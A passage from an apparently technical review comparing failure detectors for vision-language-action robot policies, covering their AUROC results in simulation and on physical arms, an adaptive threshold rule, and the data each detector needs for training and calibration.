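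Results were similar in a larger test on LIBERO-Plus, the disturbed version of the LIBERO simulations, with over 2,000 rollouts in each of four suites. With π0.5, the feature score caught 20 to 44 per cent of failures, the plan score 58 to 93 per cent and the combination 78 to 94 per cent. The published rates imply false alarms in 6 to 14 per cent of successes, roughly what two limits of 5 per cent would allow. The figures for X-VLA can't all be right, because the combination raises an alarm whenever the feature score does, yet on LIBERO-10 the feature score reportedly caught every failure and the combination only 74 per cent.

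### P²: falling behind schedule

The P² detector measures progress instead of familiarity. Bhardwaj and colleagues train a linear probe on successful demonstrations alone to estimate how much of the task remains. The detector's score, which is the same kind they use in their disturbance tests, rises as the robot falls behind schedule.

This design makes very early alarms unlikely. A robot that has made no progress after 20 per cent of the normal duration is 0.2 behind, so it can't cross a threshold of 0.3 until 30 per cent has passed.

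Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 demonstrations of six VLABench tasks. SAFE's networks were trained on the same demonstrations plus 300 failed rollouts. The test used 600 other rollouts, half of them failures. Its labels mark actual failures, unlike those in the disturbance tests. The table gives AUROC for whole rollouts and for individual steps. The results on unseen tasks are averages over all 20 ways of training on three tasks and testing on the other three.

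| Detector | Trained on failures | Rollouts, all tasks | Steps, all tasks | Rollouts, unseen | Steps, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P² | No | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 | 0.794 |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.803 |
| LogpZO | No | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 | 0.571 |
| Spread of sampled actions | No | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.843 | 0.800 |

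Failure labels help little for whole rollouts. SAFE-MLP leads P² by two points on all tasks, and the two are nearly equal on unseen ones. For individual steps, SAFE-MLP leads by 11 points on all tasks and 7 on unseen ones, so the labels seem to help most in identifying when the robot is failing.

P² may also benefit from the length problem, because its score includes elapsed time. Bhardwaj and colleagues report neither results at a common cut-off nor a comparison with a detector that uses only elapsed time. Elapsed time should also help P² classify individual steps, because steps labelled as failures come late in a rollout. SAFE-MLP's lead in classifying steps is therefore more convincing than P²'s tie in classifying whole rollouts.

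SAFE-LSTM also detected failures earlier than P². With false alarms in 5 per cent of successful rollouts, SAFE-LSTM had detected 11 per cent of failures a quarter of the way through the rollout, when P² had detected none. By halfway, SAFE-LSTM had detected 37 per cent and P² 19 per cent. By the end, P² had detected 64 per cent, SAFE-LSTM 72 per cent and SAFE-MLP 77 per cent.

On a physical Franka arm, the detectors trained without failure labels did better than those trained with them. For individual steps on unseen tasks, P² had an average AUROC of 0.81, LogpZO 0.69, SAFE-MLP 0.60 and SAFE-LSTM 0.51. However, there were only 20 rollouts for each of the six tasks, and P² oddly did much worse on pouring coffee beans when its training had included that task (0.26) than when it had not (0.84). Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the low score to failures that occur at random and are hard to see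 in the image, but that doesn't explain the high score. P² averages about 0.8 on the other five tasks whether or not its training included them, so its lead doesn't depend on the coffee-bean task.

Progress is a doubtful guide to state hallucination. If an arm misses the bowl and continues to the plate, its movements are still on schedule. The score will rise only if π0.5's activations reflect the empty gripper strongly enough to change the probe's estimate, and Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test this separately.

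### Novelty is not failure

Gu and colleagues object that treating every unfamiliar situation as a failure is too restrictive for a robot meant to take on new tasks. Such a robot may often do well in situations that its training data lack. Seligmann and colleagues accept that novelty alone is not enough, which is one reason VLA-FAIL also checks the plans.

The simulated results for P² support the objection. LogpZO was nearly as good as SAFE-MLP when trained on all six tasks, but on unseen tasks its whole-rollout AUROC fell by 27 points, while SAFE-MLP's fell by three. Distance-based methods also did much worse on unseen tasks in the tests of SAFE and VLA-TuG, although those versions used failure labels. On the physical arm, however, LogpZO beat both SAFE networks on unseen tasks.

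The objection is much weaker when the task is familiar and only the conditions change. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) ran SmolVLA, a small VLA, on simulated tasks while the lighting, objects, camera position or wear on the robot changed without notice. They compared SAFE-MLP with a novelty score, the Mahalanobis distance from earlier successes. They used the same length cut-off as SAFE's LIBERO tests, and compared failures only with successes on the same task under the same condition.

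The novelty score had a higher AUROC than SAFE-MLP on three of the five test suites, including LIBERO-Goal (0.805 to 0.729). SAFE-MLP was clearly ahead on LIBERO-10 (0.739 to 0.663), and the two were level on LIBERO-Plus. The novelty score averaged 0.73 and SAFE-MLP 0.72, so the failure labels made hardly any difference overall on these suites.

This comparison favours novelty detection in one respect, because it only looks at ranking within each condition. A good ranking doesn't mean that a threshold set under normal conditions still works under new ones. FAIL-Detect's thresholds failed in this way with the towels.

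The objection also doesn't apply to every detector that uses no failure labels. P² and the spread of sampled actions don't measure how unfamiliar a scene is, and neither got much worse on unseen tasks in simulation. LogpZO may therefore lack a signal that means the same thing on a new task, and failure labels are only one way to obtain such a signal.

None of these comparisons tests SAFE on a type of failure left out of its training, so they don't show whether a detector trained only on successes would handle new kinds of failure better.

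### Failure labels from ordinary use

Labelling is cheap if a model can do it. Podolinsky and colleagues' labels cost about a cent per failed episode. Most of the expense then lies in making robots fail on purpose. Robots in use fail without this effort, and Podolinsky and colleagues point out that operators will often already have unlabelled rollouts from them.

SFF, a monitor by Jadhav and colleagues, starts as a small network trained on successful and failed rollouts. During deployment, it keeps the hidden layers fixed and refits the last linear layer after every episode, using only whether the episode succeeded. A penalty keeps the new weights close to the original ones while there are few outcomes to learn from.

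SFF adjusts its threshold $\tau$ separately, and only after successes, because an alarm can be false only if the robot succeeded. If $M$ is the highest score in the successful episode, the update is

$$\tau\leftarrow\tau+\eta\left(\mathbf{1}[M>\tau]-\alpha\right).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.05 and a false-alarm limit $\alpha$ of 10 per cent, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one success in ten sets off the alarm. In simulation, the false-positive rate stayed at 8 to 9 per cent overall, but rose to between 19 and 37 per cent when the lighting and the objects changed together.

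The evidence from physical robots comes from 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on low-cost SO-101 arms. Jadhav and colleagues trained a monitor on ten runs of one task, then switched to another task or another version of the policy. After the switch, a frozen monitor had an AUROC of 0.536, close to guessing, while SFF reached 0.656. Both monitors scored 0.53 in the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 SFF scored 0.71 and the frozen monitor 0.51. Each task had its own fine-tuned VLA, so the frozen monitor did poorly partly because its input features came from a different network.

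Learning also reduces performance when nothing changes. Before any switch, SFF scored 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen monitor and 0.68 for SAFE-MLP. In the main tests, SFF's alarms did not stop the robot. If an alarm does stop the robot, there is no way to tell whether the episode would have failed, so the monitor gets no labels for the episodes it flags.

### What each detector needs

"Without failure data" can mean several things. The table lists the examples that each detector uses for training and for its threshold.

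| Detector | Training | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Successful demonstrations | Successful rollouts, preferably in the new conditions |
| VLA-FAIL | The VLA's fine-tuning demonstrations | Successful rollouts of each task or suite |
| P² | Demonstrations labelled with the share remaining | Held-out demonstrations |
| SAFE, Hide-and-Seek | Successful and failed rollouts | Successful rollouts |
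| VLA-TuG | Successful and failed rollouts, with onsets and types | Successful and failed rollouts, with onsets |
| SFF | Successful and failed rollouts, then every new outcome | Successful rollouts, then every new success |

P² needs the fewest rollouts, because it takes its threshold from demonstrations too. But it also needs the normal duration of each task, and a robot that works more slowly than the demonstrations will appear to be behind even when it is doing well. MEND, which checks imagined states, also trains without examples of errors, but it needs predictions known to be correct to standardise its scores.

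Collecting the successful rollouts needed to set a threshold can take many attempts. X-VLA succeeded in 21 per cent of its attempts with the T-pieces, so collecting 20 successes takes about 95 attempts and also produces about 75 failures. Someone has already judged the outcome of each attempt, so discarding the failures saves no labelling work. Training without failures makes most sense for a robot that succeeds far more often. At a 95 per cent success rate, 20 successes take about 21 attempts and yield roughly one failure.

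A developer who trains a detector without failures still needs some to test it, because successful rollouts show only how often it raises false alarms. If the detector catches 24 of 30 failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true catch rate still runs from about 63 to 90 per cent.
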